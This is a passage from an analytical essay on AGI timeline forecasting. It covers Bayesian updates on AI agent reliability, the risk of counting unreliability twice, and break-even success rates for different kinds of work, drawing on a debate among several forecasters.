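The forecaster then learns that reliability has stayed flat for two years. This result had a probability of 0.8 if reliability is a separate obstacle and 0.4 if it is a by-product of scale. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a separate obstacle becomes

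(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

and the expected date becomes

2/3 × 2040 + 1/3 × 2030 ≈ 2036.7

Flat reliability therefore moves the expected date about 20 months later. If reliability had clearly improved, the probability of a separate obstacle would have fallen to 25% and the expected date to 2032.5. Before seeing the result, the forecaster gave flat reliability a 60% chance and improvement 40%. The two possible new dates, weighted by these chances, average 2035, which was the original expected date. A forecaster who would move the date later after either result has made a mistake.

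How much a forecaster should update depends on how likely flat reliability scores would be if scale did improve reliability. Outcome consistency, for instance, can stay flat while an agent becomes much more likely to repeat its successes. A forecaster who has only that score might put the probability of a flat result at 0.8 if scale doesn't improve reliability and 0.7 if it does, which would move the expected date by only four months.

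Evidence of unreliability can make a forecast earlier if the alternative explanation implies a later date. Suppose a forecaster sees agents fail at most office work and considers two explanations equally likely. If the agents can do the work but only inconsistently, the forecaster expects AGI in 2030, and if they lack the ability, in 2040. Repeated runs then show that agents complete most of the tasks at least once. If this result is twice as likely under the first explanation as under the second, the probability of the first rises from one half to two thirds, and the expected date moves from 2035 to about 2033.3.

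### Why the starting forecast matters

In the 2023 debate, Cotra observed that doubts about any part of a four-year forecast tend to lengthen it, because there is little room for AGI to arrive sooner. Erdil's forecast was 40 years, so evidence that agents could recover from their mistakes might shorten it by decades, but might shorten Kokotajlo's by only a year or two.

A forecast can become shorter even when events match its median prediction. Greenblatt's timelines included a chance that several developments would take a very long time. One was the point at which each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, because an agent that keeps correcting its mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. If this had happened exactly when he thought most likely, it would still have ruled out the much later dates and lowered his overall estimate. (He thinks it happened somewhat earlier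 on easily checked software tasks.)

Forecasters also disagree about how to allow for unexpected difficulties. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years, while another participant in the debate defended multiplying the remaining time. For forecasts of 4 and 40 years, adding three years gives 7 and 43, while multiplying by 1.5 gives 6 and 60.

Kokotajlo thought that multiplying the predicted time to allow for delays made sense for plans but not for trends. People tend to overlook delays when they imagine the steps of a project, but nobody would halve the slope of a long-running trend in computer chips because projects run late. He had doubled the time in his own fastest scenario, which moved it from 2025 to 2027. His distinction works for METR's trend, which already includes any delays developers met in improving agents on METR's tasks. It does not cover delays in putting agents to work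 elsewhere, because the trend does not measure them.

### Counting unreliability twice

A forecast that uses a high-reliability time horizon already includes a delay for unreliability. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, for example, considers both the time horizon and the reliability level a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. The AI Futures Project later chose an 80% horizon rather than a 50% one for its automated coder.

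For example, if forecasters start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and assume a doubling every 110 days, the horizon would reach a work-year in 2.8 years. A critic might then divide the starting horizon by five because agents are unreliable, which is roughly the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found. That would lengthen the forecast to 3.5 years, but it would count unreliability twice, because using the 80% horizon already adjusts for it.

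A critic can argue for a later date without counting unreliability twice. The milestone might require 99% success, the 80% horizon might grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, or agents might be less reliable at real work than on METR's tasks. Each is a claim about an input to the forecast, and forecasters can test it separately.

The same mistake can occur in a Bayesian update. If the forecaster in the worked example had already considered the flat scores when judging the two explanations equally likely, those scores should not change the estimate again. If the forecaster had started from even odds, updated to two thirds and then used the same scores again, the probability of a separate obstacle would rise to 80% and the expected date would move 16 months later, to 2038, without any new evidence.

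People who argue for shorter timelines can double count too. Greenblatt warns against treating AI's growing help with research as a new reason for faster progress if the forecast already assumes that progress speeds up as automation approaches.

### How much reliability each milestone needs

The success rate that makes an agent worth using depends on what its failures cost. If a success is worth V, each attempt costs a to run and check, and each failure does further damage C, an agent with success rate p produces an average gain of

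pV − (1 − p)C − a

This is positive when p is greater than (C + a)/(C + V). The table uses invented figures, with a success worth $100 and each attempt costing $10:

| Work | Damage from a failure | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment that a program can check | $0 | 10% |
| An office task for a client | $300 | 78% |
| A change to a live payment system | $50,000 | 99.8% |

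An agent that fails most of the time can still be useful for research if its results can be checked reliably and each attempt is cheap. Greenblatt thinks this applies to writing faster versions of well-specified experiments, building simple internal tools and testing prompts. It does not apply to changes to a full-scale training run, because researchers can check those changes only with expensive experiments.

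AI research as a whole therefore doesn't have a single reliability threshold. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides it into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Unreliable agents could speed up many of these tasks while leaving the rest to people. If agents made four fifths of the work practically instantaneous, the remaining fifth would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of five. That would bring later milestones much closer, but it would not be full automation.

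To replace a remote worker, an agent has to match the worker's value to the employer, not just break even. In the office example, someone who charges $40 and succeeds 98% of the time produces an average gain of $52 per task. The agent needs a success rate of about 91% to match that. A job also consists of many tasks, and an employer can't dismiss the worker if the agent is unfit for an important one.

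Good results on individual tasks may have little effect on employment. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while the economic effects of AI remained small. Slow adoption could explain part of this gap, so unreliability may not be the only cause.

Unsupervised work with costly errors needs the most reliability. The payment system in the table allows fewer than two failures in 1,000 attempts, and a company that feared a larger loss would demand higher reliability. The comparison with self-driving cars fits this work much better than it fits checkable research. An AI that could do every job would need to meet this standard, but an AI might be able to speed up its own development before meeting it.

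This is also why Cotra and Narayanan are partly addressing different questions. Narayanan expects AI to transform companies gradually over decades, as one industry after another adapts. Cotra worries more about the first place where AI has explosive effects than about the last job it takes over. She fears that AI companies could use AI almost entirely for their own research for a few years, so the outside world would notice little until very capable systems arrived.

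### Where the two sides part

The disagreement that most affects forecast dates is over whether time horizons at high reliability will grow as fast as 50% horizons. Nobody has measured that growth at 99% reliability. If high-reliability horizons grow much more slowly, agents could remain unable to do high-stakes work unsupervised long after they have automated much of AI research.

The two sides also disagree about whether agents can recover from errors that no automatic test exposes. Kokotajlo expected the weaknesses of 2023 to shrink quickly. Erdil expected that even after ten years, systems would fail in bizarre ways and might lose track of long chains of reasoning. Another comment under *AI Timelines* notes that AI has since advanced much faster than in Erdil's typical scenario. But Greenblatt found in 2026 that agents often fail to recognise their mistakes on tasks that are hard to check,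 and that their judgement improves much more slowly than their ability to carry out work.

Narayanan thinks agents will often have to learn to be reliable from rare failures inside real organisations, which takes time and requires customers who will tolerate the mistakes. Cotra thinks training on games, simulations and AI companies' own work might carry over to other jobs. If it did, companies could make agents more reliable before releasing them, and the slow progress of self-driving would be a poor guide to how quickly agents will become reliable.

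Cotra asked Narayanan about two results that might change his mind. The first was an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing" because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. The second was evidence that AI companies let their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move significant sums of money, which he agreed would substantially change his views. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence that unreliable systems can speed up research, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trusts them with these responsibilities.
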